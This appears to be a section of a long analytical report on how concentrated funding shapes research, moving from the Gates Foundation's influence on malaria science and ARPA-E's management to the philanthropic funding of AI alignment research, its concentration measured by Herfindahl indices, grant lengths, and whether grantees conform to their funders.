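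The foundation rejected Kochi's argument, according to Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?*. Its later *Strategy Overview* (2011) presents its work as filling gaps by concentrating on problems of the poor that get too little attention and money. The Lancet's editorial *What has the Gates Foundation done for global health?* (2009) criticised the foundation but credited it with bringing new dynamism and scientific commitment to global health. A funder that fills a gap can still dominate it afterwards, so this defence doesn't really answer Kochi's complaint about reviewers.

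Kochi was not a neutral witness either. The Women's Bioethics Blog's *Science* (2008) reported that the WHO said he didn't speak for it, and Foreign Policy Blogs' *Does Gates's Money Buy Too Much Influence?* (2008) suggested that the quarrel might be a turf war. His own use of evidence was open to question. GiveWell (2009), a charity evaluator, republished a complaint from the blog Aid Watch that in early 2008 he had announced falls of 50–60% in child deaths from malaria in three African countries. The WHO never finalised the report behind those figures, and its malaria report that September contradicted them. Aid Watch objected because Bill and Melinda Gates kept repeating the figures. In this case, an outside critic was free to correct both the funder and its accuser.

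Others shared some of Kochi's concerns. Crosscut's *'The Lancet' critique of the Gates Foundation* (2009) quotes an observer who said "everyone is a client", and notes that the WHO was the foundation's fourth-largest grantee. An organisation in that position has reason to distance itself from a critical memo, whether or not the memo is right. But Kochi gave only his opinion in the memo, without data. Somebody could have tested that opinion by comparing anonymous reviews of Gates-funded work by scientists who did and didn't have funding from the foundation.

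Evidence of steering is stronger. Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria at a conference in 2007, and research priorities began to change. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research* describes growing interest in drugs that block transmission and in the form of malaria common in Asia and South America, which can lie dormant in the body and return. Kochi thought mosquito nets would be a better use of the money and accused the foundation of pressing scientists to follow its approach, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008). The eradication goal narrowed the field's aims, but it also widened research in one respect by directing scientists to a neglected form of the disease. A greater concern is that the scientists the foundation assembled to write the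 research plan for eradication were its own grantees.

### What made the difference

These few cases can't prove that any arrangement works, but they suggest why concentration does more harm in some fields than in others. The most important factor is probably whether a scientist can go to another funder. The Good Science Project lists several who did. The cancer biologist Mina Bissell couldn't get NIH money for 15 years and relied on the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. The Office of Naval Research supported Leon Cooper's work on neural networks when both the NIH and the National Science Foundation refused to fund it. Reviewers rejected nine of Ed Boyden's first ten grant applications, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy gave him nearly $3 million for a new kind of microscopy. We hear about these people because they succeeded, but their cases show that a second funder helps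 most when it judges differently from the first. A philanthropist who gives scientists more choice in biology, where the NIH dominates, can leave them with less in a small field where the same philanthropist is the main source of money.

Scientists can also manage without a second funder if their work is cheap and their salaries are secure. Braben says that before about 1970 most academics with modest needs could work on any problem they liked without writing a proposal. If he is right, Weaver's refusal would have hindered a theorist much less than it hindered someone who needed an expensive instrument.

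Independent reviewers may matter more after the research than before it. ARPA-E's directors often overruled reviewers, which let them fund projects that a panel would have missed. Because the agency had collected the reviews, outsiders could later check how those projects did. Venture Research had no reviewers at either stage, so we have to rely on Braben's account of the results. Kochi's complaint is serious because malaria research might have lost the people who could say that a favoured approach wasn't working.

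Turnover among officers keeps one person's taste from shaping a field for decades. Weaver was with the Rockefeller Foundation for 27 years, while ARPA-E's directors serve three-year terms, which the agency can renew. The finished projects that Goldstein and Kearney studied lasted 2.7 years on average. If each director serves only one term and projects start at random points in it, about nine in ten will still be running when the director who chose them leaves. A successor with other interests may have little patience for them. Turnover therefore widens the choice of new projects but makes promises of long support less believable.

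ARPA-E also gives scientists little freedom after the award. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes how staff can abandon a project or change its budget and timetable. Close management suits an agency with technical targets, but researchers must keep satisfying the director, whereas BP's researchers were free to pursue surprising results. Of the four routes, freedom after the award mainly blocks adaptation and silence, and it does not affect who gets chosen.

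### Ten officers or ten funders

By the usual measure of concentration, a field with a single funder is as concentrated as it could be, even if that funder has ten autonomous officers. A field with ten funders has an effective number of ten, even if they all hire from the same circle.

Suppose each decider has a 10% chance of liking an unusual idea, and the researcher can approach ten of them. If they are ten officers at a single funder who judge separately, the idea has a 65% chance of finding a backer. If they are ten funders who think so alike that they reach the same verdict 80% of the time and judge separately otherwise, the chance is only 21%. Ten independent funders would also give a 65% chance, so in this example the chance depends on how many people judge independently, regardless of how many organisations they work for.

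But researchers have to believe that the officers are free to make their own decisions. If they assume that all ten follow the head of the foundation, many with unusual ideas won't apply. If fewer than about a third of them apply, the single funder supports fewer unusual ideas than the ten like-minded funders, assuming everyone still applies to those ten. The officers must also be willing to consider the same proposals. At ARPA-E each director runs a separate programme, so a battery researcher usually has only one director who might say yes, and the chance of funding falls back to 10%.

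This calculation leaves out other weaknesses of the single funder. All ten officers work for the same employer, so a grantee who publicly embarrasses it may worry about losing every source of money at once. With ten funders, a critic of one can turn to the other nine, unless people in the circle warn each other about troublemakers. The single funder may also lose interest in the field. Venture Research lasted 10 to 13 years, depending on the account, so a scientist with a 20-year problem would have needed another backer even if Braben had always said yes.

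A funder could test how independent its officers are by giving several of them the same unusual proposals and recording their verdicts before they talk to one another. Ten funders could do the same with applications that one of them had rejected. If the other nine nearly always rejected them too, applicants would have much less choice than ten independent funders would give them.

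## Whether philanthropic money frees alignment researchers from publish or perish

Private donors don't have to count papers when they choose whom to fund. For alignment researchers, this could make up for some of the drawbacks of depending on so few donors. The argument is that philanthropic grants don't require journal papers, so researchers who hold them feel less pressure to publish. They then take more risks, because a project that yields no paper no longer threatens their income. It is mostly true that these grants don't require journal papers. The claim that they reduce the pressure to publish holds better outside universities than inside them, and nobody has properly tested whether researchers take more risks as a result.

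### What the grants pay for

In 2025 Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy, held an open competition for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on it over five months. The published terms, in *Request for Proposals* (2025), don't require grantees to write journal papers. Applicants first sent in 300 words, and staff hoped to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could fund a single project of six months to two years, a new professor's laboratory, or a nonprofit's general operating costs.

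Other open calls also fund projects. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for larger ones, all lasting one to three years. Its staff and outside reviewers judge proposals on rigour, feasibility and fit with the foundation's research agenda, among other things. A joint call described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* covers only one or two years. These terms are generally shorter than an R01's.

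The British government's AI Security Institute funds 60 alignment projects in fields from mathematics to cognitive science. It supervises grantees more closely than most philanthropists do, requiring them to attend regular meetings and report progress against financial and non-financial performance metrics.

General support gives more freedom because it pays for an organisation's work as a whole. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends such grants, mostly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to pay. Longterm Wiki's copy of the fund's grant list includes a 2025 recommendation of $79,000 for general support of a project called Algorithm Design. The fund asks for no reports and generally doesn't track what grantees do afterwards, though whoever pays the grant may ask for reports. The organisation can therefore change direction, but its researchers need their managers' agreement to do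 so.

Individuals mostly get small, short grants. In *Funding for alignment research* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered independent researchers $10,000 a month for one to twelve months, from a budget of about $120,000 for the year. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialises in small grants, suggested in an early call that applicants spend a few months on an open problem and produce "a few blog posts or videos" (*Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday*). The examples in Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* run from three months of independent study to a professor's one-year sabbatical, and the programme also pays for degrees. Grantees must report any other income, and Coefficient may then change the amount or length of the grant.

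These small grants can be flexible. Bryce Cai received one covering three to six months and planned to work through introductory alignment projects. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship, Coefficient Giving supported the change of plan. He built a test of how well AI agents can use biological design tools, and SecureBio later hired him.

The longest awards are fellowships. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, pays PhD students' tuition for five years, with a possible extension. It also gives those at American, British and Canadian universities $40,000 a year. To keep their funding, fellows in the 2024 round had to remain eligible and submit a progress report of about one page each year (*Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI*). Postdoctoral fellows in the 2023 round could receive three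 years of funding, subject to annual reports (*AI Existential Safety Fellowships*).

AI companies, by contrast, usually hire safety researchers without a fixed end date. They have no grants to renew, but the company can redirect their work or end their jobs when its priorities change.

| Arrangement | Length | What the funder chooses | How to get more money | Freedom to change direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
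| Schmidt Sciences project grants | One to three years | A proposal | Presumably a new proposal | Limited by the project |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund general support | Annual rounds, with no advertised term | An organisation | A new application to a new group of judges | High for the organisation, less certain for its staff |
| Coefficient Giving grants to individuals | Three months to a year in most examples | A person with a short plan | A new application | High in at least one case |
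| Future of Life Institute PhD fellowships | Five years | A student | Short yearly reports | High within AI safety, if the supervisor agrees |
| AI Security Institute grants | Set for each project | A proposal | Presumably a new proposal | Limited by the grant agreement |
| AI company jobs | Usually open-ended | An employee | Keeping the employer satisfied | Up to the employer |

None of these funders advertises anything like the two years of money that HHMI provides after a failed review.

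### How far the money goes

Based on a volunteer's estimates of spending, the average AI safety grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving (226 grants), $390,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (89), $370,000 at Schmidt Sciences (27) and $26,000 at Manifund (234), a platform where individual donors and advisers make quick, small grants. These figures are rough and cover all of AI safety, including policy work.

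The typical grant may also be much smaller than the mean, because a few large grants can raise an average. If ten of Coefficient's grants had been worth $20 million each, they would have made up half of its $400 million, and the other 216 would have averaged about $930,000.

The averages also don't show how long a grant lasts. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, an appeal for donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, estimates that $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years of work. At that price, $1.8 million could employ 18 people for one year or three people for six years, and the two groups would have very different reasons to be cautious. Manifund's average grant would pay one person for about three months.

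### Who still wants papers

Even if a philanthropist doesn't require papers, a university may still expect them. Applicants for the Future of Life Institute's fellowship need an adviser who will support their work on AI safety, and any new adviser must agree to support it too. Advisers' own reputations depend partly on their students' publications. After five years, the student also needs a job, often with an employer who looks at the publication list first. Myers and Tham found that longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, which suggests that funders' rules aren't the only influence on junior academics.

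Researchers outside universities have more freedom. John Wentworth described his work as an independent researcher in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He set his own research agenda, published most of his work on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and expected to earn about $90,000 that year. Each grant application took him about a day, and he usually got a decision within about a month. His account is good evidence that someone can do alignment research without writing for journals, though, like Capecchi's recollections, it comes from someone for whom the arrangement worked.

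Even he had to do a lot of work before anyone paid him. He left his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant about a year later, though he thinks someone who knew from the start what they wanted to do would need only a few months. Biologists who collect preliminary data before applying face a similar problem, but they can often pay for that work with an earlier grant. A newcomer to alignment may have to use savings, so mostly people who can afford this risk will tend to take it.

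### What replaces publication

Wentworth also summarises how one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers thought about applications. To succeed, an applicant usually needed an application that showed an understanding of the problem and a real strategy, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or visible online writing that showed the same understanding. He thought newcomers should expect to rely on the writing. *Why I'm not yet a full-time technical alignment researcher* describes the same expectation from the perspective of someone without funding, who needed evidence "legible" to a funder and knew the recommended way to provide it was posting on a blog or LessWrong.

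Past output also helped established researchers get funding. When the Long-Term Future Fund gave Wentworth $35,000 to test whether different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts, it praised the "huge amount of high-quality work" he had already produced (*May 2021*, 2021). Four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score. At the salary he reported, the grant would last less than five months.

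Failure still seems to hurt researchers less when they write forum posts than when they write papers. A researcher can write a useful post about an intuition, a choice of problem or an approach that didn't work, whereas a journal would probably reject all three. The laboratory in the earlier example, which needed three papers to survive, would have had much less reason to avoid its risky project if its funder had accepted three thoughtful posts about a failure instead. Posts also help with the problem Gross and Bergstrom identified, that outsiders can't tell whether a researcher failed because the project was risky or because they did little work. Readers can see that someone who explains their reasoning every few weeks is working.

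A researcher on short grants has to persuade funders repeatedly. Suppose each renewal has an 80% chance. Someone on six-month grants needs five renewals to work for three years without a break, and has only a 33% chance of getting them all. With one-year grants, the chance is 64%. Six-month grants would need a renewal rate of about 91% to match that. A short grant also leaves less time to recover from a bad start, even if applying takes only a day.

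General support has a similar drawback. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires a new application each round, warns that past funding doesn't guarantee more, and changes the people who make the recommendations. A round takes six to eight months, so an organisation with one year's money would have to apply again four to six months after receiving it, long before a slow project had produced anything. The fund also makes faster grants between rounds, which can cover a gap.

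New judges may be more open to an idea that the last ones rejected, and the fund gives this as a reason to apply again. But changing judges makes it harder for the fund to commit to forgiving early failure, because the people who approved a risky plan may not be there to judge its results.

Some researchers find the uncertainty hard to live with. *Uncommon career advice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains about long waits for grant decisions with no indication of when they will end. Several people told its author about their own experiences, and some who had been funded more than once had decided not to reapply and left their work. These accounts come from people who chose to complain, so they can't show how common the problem is. They suggest that a funder could relieve some of the pressure by replying on time, without lengthening its grants.

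Researchers who don't expect to live on grants forever also need to impress employers. Coefficient Giving's profile of Alexandra Souly, who left Microsoft to study machine learning with its support, mentions several papers and benchmarks she worked on and a job at the AI Security Institute. That is a reasonable way to show that a programme meant to help people into careers has succeeded, but a current grantee who reads it would probably conclude that papers still matter.

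### From less pressure to more risk

Researchers who no longer worried about publishing might still not take more risks. Ederer and Manso's experiment suggests that reducing demands on researchers may not be enough unless funders also reward those whose bold projects eventually work.

Funders can also turn down risky proposals before the research begins. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites, including tests of whether models only pretend to share their developers' aims. It set a "high bar" for three others: more transparent model designs, conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than people. It advised applicants considering several areas to avoid these three.

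This doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy was averse to risk. It described research on superhuman systems as one of its two main motivations and said it was open to early-stage work. It acknowledged that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew well. A funder may set a high bar because it expects most proposals in an area to be weak, or because its staff can't tell which are good. But a researcher with an untested theory would have had to meet a higher standard than one proposing another experiment in a favoured area, and permission to publish on a forum wouldn't have changed that.

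Schmidt Sciences is most interested in large proposals that would change what the field believes is possible. It asks applicants to explain what everyone would learn if the project failed, which makes it easier to propose an experiment with uncertain results. But it also warns that vague promises to "explore" are a common reason for rejection, and that applicants should describe concrete experiments and baselines. Researchers who know what to try but not whether it will work fit these criteria much better than those still looking for the right question, whom Wentworth thinks alignment especially needs.

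The Long-Term Future Fund responds to such concerns by describing itself as a funder of "weirder" projects that might have a large impact. Its willingness to fund early-stage researchers outside the big laboratories is probably valuable, since they have few other sources of money. But the fund's description of itself is also testimony, made in a fundraising appeal, and weird projects aren't necessarily risky.

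No published study seems to compare how much risk alignment researchers take under these arrangements. Comparing independent researchers with university employees wouldn't show whether the arrangement itself affects risk-taking, because people who like unusual ideas may be more willing to give up a university job. The citation measures that Azoulay and Greenblatt used for biology would also miss much of the work, since many independent researchers write forum posts instead of papers.

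Some short grants are justifiable even if they discourage risk, because a funder that knows little about a newcomer can learn a lot from three months' work. The National Science Foundation similarly learned about the ice at the South Pole before paying for a telescope there. Short grants become a problem when a successful trial grant leads only to another one. After two or three successful trials, the funder has much of the evidence it needs to offer a researcher several years of funding.

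### Losing the check along with the pressure

Writing a paper takes time that a researcher could spend on a risky experiment, but it also gives other people a chance to find mistakes. Forum readers can find mistakes too, and they often reply faster than a journal. If three reviewers each have a 30% chance of spotting an error, together they have a 66% chance of catching it. Twenty forum readers with a 5% chance each would do almost as well, at 64%, but three such readers would catch it only 14% of the time.

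Ideas that look promising probably get more readers. Wentworth says many experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't seem promising, because explaining an objection takes a lot of work and there are too many posts to read. An unfashionable idea may therefore get the least criticism, whereas a conference would have assigned it reviewers whether they liked it or not. Its author might take silence for a lack of objections and continue for years with a method that somebody could have quickly shown to be wrong.

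Researchers exploring risky ideas need feedback to learn when to stop, as in Manso's model. A funder that wants to remove the pressure to publish could pay a few critics to read a grantee's work each year, and keep their comments separate from the decision on renewal. The grantee would get criticism without having to turn every result into a paper. If a funder doesn't ask for reports or follow its grantees, as is generally true of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the critics have to come from somewhere else.

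### The longest awards so far

The Future of Life Institute's PhD fellowship has the longest fixed term of these awards and requires only a one-page report. But it goes to students, whereas HHMI picks scientists who have already run a laboratory for years. Even if the fellowship led to bold work, that wouldn't show whether the same terms would help established alignment researchers, who might need staff and computing power more than a stipend. The Future of Life Institute gives no date for its next postdoctoral round, so students can't plan on moving from the PhD fellowship to a postdoctoral one.

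Schmidt Sciences runs AI2050, a better-funded programme for established researchers that covers uses of AI in science and medicine as well as safety. The 21 early-career and seven senior fellows in its fourth cohort share $18 million over three years (University of Cambridge, *Cambridge researcher awarded Schmidt Sciences fellowship to ensure AI benefits society*). Each gets an average of about $214,000 a year, enough for a small group. One fellow said the award gave him "the freedom – and the responsibility" to turn his ideas into tools (Oxford Sparks, *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship*), though winners tend to say such things in announcements. The funding also lasts less time than many R01s.

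Open Philanthropy once ran a PhD fellowship with unusually open terms, giving fellows a "broad mandate" to work out which research would be most valuable and to act on their conclusions. Adam Gleave, a member of the 2022 class, went on to co-found and run FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, and later won an AI2050 fellowship from Schmidt Sciences (*Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow*). His career shows that Open Philanthropy could pick a capable person, but he might have done as well on an ordinary stipend. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Schmidt Sciences seems to have published a comparison of its fellows with the applicants it narrowly turned down.

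*Alignment Fellowship*, a proposal on LessWrong, would have been closer to HHMI's approach. Anyone could nominate a researcher, and the three with the most votes would each receive about two years of support, though that would still be too short for a project like Capecchi's. Someone who had already tried similar things replied that knowing "someone believes in me" motivates people much more than "funding stress" does.

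## Whether alignment researchers conform to their funders' views

Freedom from journals may be worth little if researchers have to please a funder instead. The argument that they do has five steps. First, a few funders supply most of the money that comes from outside the AI companies. Second, grantees could not replace the largest funder if it withdrew. Third, researchers can tell what that funder believes. Fourth, the funder therefore chooses people who already agree with it, or people change their plans to suit it. Fifth, the field ends up narrower than it would if the same people were competing to publish. There is good evidence for the first three steps, but the support for the last two is mainly testimony, and some of the evidence points the other way.

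### How concentrated the money is

The 1 November edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving provided $409 million of the roughly $566 million that the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025, or 72%. For 2026, Manifund expects Coefficient Giving to provide $1 billion of about $1.85 billion, or 54%. The next largest funders in the 2026 estimates are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, at $250 million, and Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises donors, at $200 million.

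Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, which reaches 10,000 when there is only one participant. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of funders. The index for 2025 is about 5,400, with about 5,220 from Coefficient Giving's share and about 190 from the seven other funders. It is expected to be about 3,300 in 2026. Under American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. That threshold was written for companies that might raise prices, so it is only a rough benchmark for philanthropy.

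The result depends on what one counts, though the index stays well above 1,800 on every version in the table.

| Basis | Coefficient Giving's share | Herfindahl index | Equal funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 72% | 5,400 | 1.8 |
| 2025, counting only Coefficient's main AI fund | 67% | 4,800 | 2.1 |
| 2026, expected | 54% | 3,300 | 3.0 |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 4,200 | 2.4 |
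| 2026, with Dustin Moskovitz's money counted together | 56% | 3,500 | 2.9 |

The second row leaves out an $85 million fund for global catastrophic risks in general. The fourth leaves out the OpenAI Foundation because researchers cannot apply to it for AI safety grants and it had not published a list of those grants by November. The last row counts donors, rather than organisations, as the funders. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2026 Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors fund projects together.

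Manifund relies on public records and guesses. Coefficient's true share may be higher because its database omits some large grants. Some money also appears twice, because Coefficient supports organisations that make grants of their own. For example, according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, $12 million from Open Philanthropy pays for FAR.AI's grants to academics and independent researchers.

Other gaps make the field look more concentrated than it is. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, when Coefficient gave much less than it does now. Manifund may therefore be missing some donors or using a narrower definition. The list also leaves out governments and the AI companies' own research. About $650 million more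 from many small sources would bring the 2026 index down to 1,800. The companies may spend that much on their own safety research, but outside researchers can't apply for it.

The forecasts for 2026 are especially uncertain. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Longview's giving by doubling its growth over half a year, which gave about $350 million instead of $200 million. With that edition's figures, the index was about 3,800.

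All these totals include policy work and training, so none of them measures how concentrated funding is for alignment research alone. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Without similar figures from other funders, we can't calculate its share of the funding for this research.

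### Where else a grantee could go

If Coefficient Giving had withdrawn in 2025, the other funders on Manifund's list would have needed to give 3.6 times as much to replace its funding, compared with 2.2 times as much in 2026. According to Coefficient Giving, many of its leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source but have trouble achieving this. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its work on AI policy, wrote in replies to readers of his *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that some good organisations stay short of money because they are looking for other donors, whose money is scarcer than Coefficient's.

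An organisation can have several funders and still depend on one. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces commitments made during 2025 by a "diverse group" of organisations and names five principal supporters. One of them, Coefficient, made a grant of $28.7 million over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. If FAR.AI counted the whole grant in its total, the other funders together provided only a small part of the money.

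A researcher with an unusual idea can apply for only a small share of the money, because most of it goes to people whom funders seek out. Six of the funders on Manifund's list take general applications, and together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, less than 8% of the total. In November 2026, Coefficient's open calls covered training, events and new organisations, but not research projects in general.

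Some of the smaller sources of money have also shrunk. The Long-Term Future Fund, which described itself as a home for "weirder" projects, closed in August 2026 and was replaced by a successor with about $4 million to give in 2026. The Future of Life Institute has paused its PhD fellowship. But the German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years for a fund that supports people rather than set projects. Lightcone Commons expects to grant about $45 million in its first round, and its evaluators include Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of Coefficient, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who publicly invited people to refute his account of the funder's history (Yudkowsky, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*). A researcher whom Coefficient's staff find unconvincing might have a better chance of funding from these evaluators.

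Coefficient advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of whom could give billions. If they followed its advice closely, their donations would lower the index without increasing the number of people making independent decisions. But Muehlhauser (2024) writes in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that these donors decline most of the recommendations they receive.

### What researchers can tell

Coefficient Giving makes many of its views public. Its 2025 call for technical research listed the areas it favoured and those it discouraged, and its CEO explained the reasoning in a letter. Staff had concluded that a lack of useful research paradigms was no longer the main constraint on technical safety, which was now short of money and people. Someone who, like Wentworth, thinks the field still has no adequate paradigm would know from this that the largest funder disagrees.

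Researchers are less good at guessing why it rejects particular proposals. Muehlhauser says most of the guesses he has come across are wrong, and that his team often turns down work it considers valuable because another funder would be a better fit. Mistaken guesses can still narrow research, because people who believe a funder dislikes a topic may avoid it even when the funder would have welcomed a proposal.

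The donor's views may be harder to discern than those of the staff. In a podcast introduced in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (Telleen-Lawton, 2025), Habryka argues that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024, and that this restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. According to Habryka, a project had to be obviously safe for the donor's reputation, even if the actual risk was low. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which had lost funding from the same source, so he was well informed but had a stake in the matter.

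Moskovitz partly accepted the criticism. In the online discussion of Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawals, he told Habryka that if Habryka was right about how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He added that he hadn't intended this and would try to reduce it. His remark was about the funder's employees, so it doesn't show whether researchers changed their work. But cautious staff could affect researchers by discouraging proposals the donor might dislike.

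Having a second funder doesn't always make it safer to speak freely. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to Wentworth, whom it had funded before. It objected to his public statements, which it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF", rather than to his research. Donors are entitled to make such decisions, but other grantees may become more careful about what they write in public, even on questions the fund would have been happy for them to debate.

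### Whether research follows the money

The strongest sign of a narrow portfolio is from 2024, when 68% of Open Philanthropy's recorded technical safety funding went to testing and benchmarking AI models, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. The records cover only $28 million of the $46 million Open Philanthropy says it gave, so the true share could be anywhere from about 41% to 80%. This concentration may reflect what the funder wanted, what good applicants proposed, or both.

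Coefficient has since funded a wider range of work. It made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, and in 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. It also gave an initial $10 million towards an institute where the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. These grants are evidence against the idea that Coefficient supports only experiments on current models. They also raise a new concern, because one organisation's leaders will now decide what many researchers work on.

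On technical safety, the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, moved towards a view that others already held. If researchers had been copying it, it should have changed its mind before they did. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on the view that better AI models had made technical research more worthwhile, and that by October 2025 it was "playing catch-up". It was glad that another fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been supporting such work.

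Coefficient also complains that people don't propose what it wants. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists gaps Coefficient wants filled, such as better specifications of how AI models should behave, and says that Coefficient and other funders receive few promising applications for most of the activities they consider desirable. If researchers readily adapted to funders' wishes, there would be more such applications. However, many of the gaps require founding an organisation or working on policy, which most researchers can't easily do. Moving from one kind of machine learning experiment to another is much easier.

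The complaint has led Coefficient to steer the field more directly. Muehlhauser describes how its staff identify a gap, look for a founder and help that person start an organisation. They had closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. Two months earlier, Coefficient's CEO had warned in a letter against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. A founder recruited for a project Coefficient designed may still have a good deal of freedom, but the more such projects the field has, the more it depends on the staff having chosen the right gaps.

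Coefficient has also made it easier for individual staff to make grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigates it, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its AI teams have 43 people, so this could allow many different judgements within one funder, provided applicants can take the same idea to more than one team.

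Muehlhauser's best answer to the charge of conformity is that he and his colleagues have funded hundreds of people who disagree with them about basic premises, including whether AI could cause a global catastrophe. Some grantees advocate nearly opposite policies. This is good evidence that disagreement doesn't rule out a grant, but we don't know how many critics they rejected or how many never applied. One critic replied that Open Philanthropy's staff seemed happy to fund people who criticised them, but guessed that Good Ventures was less tolerant.

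Another reader of Muehlhauser's post wanted to work on increasing human intelligence, which many people in AI safety consider an important second or third priority. This reader thought applying for a job choosing such grants would be a waste of time without some sign that Coefficient was interested, and had asked a couple of people there but got no answer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund held a separate round for human self-enhancement in 2026, with $2 million to $4 million to give. A second funder with different interests can keep a topic funded, though on a much smaller budget.

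Other researchers think more funders would make little difference. One argued in a forum discussion that technical AI safety had too few grantmakers who understood the research, and that it mattered less which organisations employed them. This researcher largely agreed with Open Philanthropy's technical views and conceded that someone who strongly disagreed might see more value in new organisations. Surveys of current grantees will therefore probably understate the harm of concentrated funding, because people who agree with the funder are more likely to be grantees.

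### Two large funders or one twice the size

In July 2026, Jack Lewars said he would rather have a second funder the size of Coefficient Giving than have Coefficient double in size. By Manifund's 2026 figures, doubling Coefficient would raise the Herfindahl index of funding concentration to about 5,100, while adding a second funder of its size would lower it to about 2,600.

Lewars thinks the test of concentration is whether another funder could take over as a grantee's main supporter if the largest one left, and that often none could. One programme officer's uncertain judgement can then decide whether an organisation survives. He also argues that a single funder's blind spots and scandals endanger the whole field, and that the same staff can't be good at assessing both $100,000 and $100 million grants. He has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving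 think of that?"

That anecdote is some of the most direct evidence of adaptation, but it isn't conclusive. Lewars doesn't say which organisations he means, and he works across several causes, including global health, so they may not have worked on alignment. Any sensible organisation considers how its main funder will react, and he doesn't report that any of them changed its plans. Lewars also has a financial interest in the question, because he runs a firm that advises large donors and manages a fund of his own. He acknowledges this and advises readers to discount his argument accordingly.

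He considers several objections. New funders would compete for the few experienced grantmakers, make worse decisions at first and sometimes fund the same work as another funder. They might also hire people from the same circle with the same opinions, which would limit the benefit, as in the earlier example of ten like-minded funders. If each funder had a 10% chance of liking an unusual idea, a second funder that judged independently would raise the chance of support to 19%. One that adopted the first funder's verdict 80% of the time, and judged independently otherwise, would raise it to only about 12%.

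Lewars replies that there are capable people outside the usual circle, including many of the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. This is a reasonable answer for global health but a poor one for alignment research, where a grantmaker has to judge, for example, whether a proof about AI oversight is likely to lead to useful results. Academic computer scientists and mathematicians would be better candidates, although many would need time to learn the field.

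Lewars takes the unilateralist's curse most seriously. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project gets funded even if only the most optimistic of them supports it. If each funder has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one backs it is about 10% with two funders and 54% with fifteen. Lewars thinks a field with fewer than fifteen large funders would be fairly safe, especially if they shared their assessments, and he points out that a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake.

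Sharing their assessments would help if the funders acted on them. If three funders backed a project only when at least two approved, the chance of backing the harmful one would fall to 0.7%. But the same rule would reject unusual ideas that only one funder liked, making the funders as cautious as an ordinary review panel. The funders could instead confer only about projects that might do serious harm, such as research that could make dangerous AI systems easier to build, and decide separately about everything else.

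The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried something similar. In 2026 it asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. The panel had no veto. One member, FAR.AI, receives money from the fund, so such consultation can also give established grantees some influence over newcomers' chances of funding.

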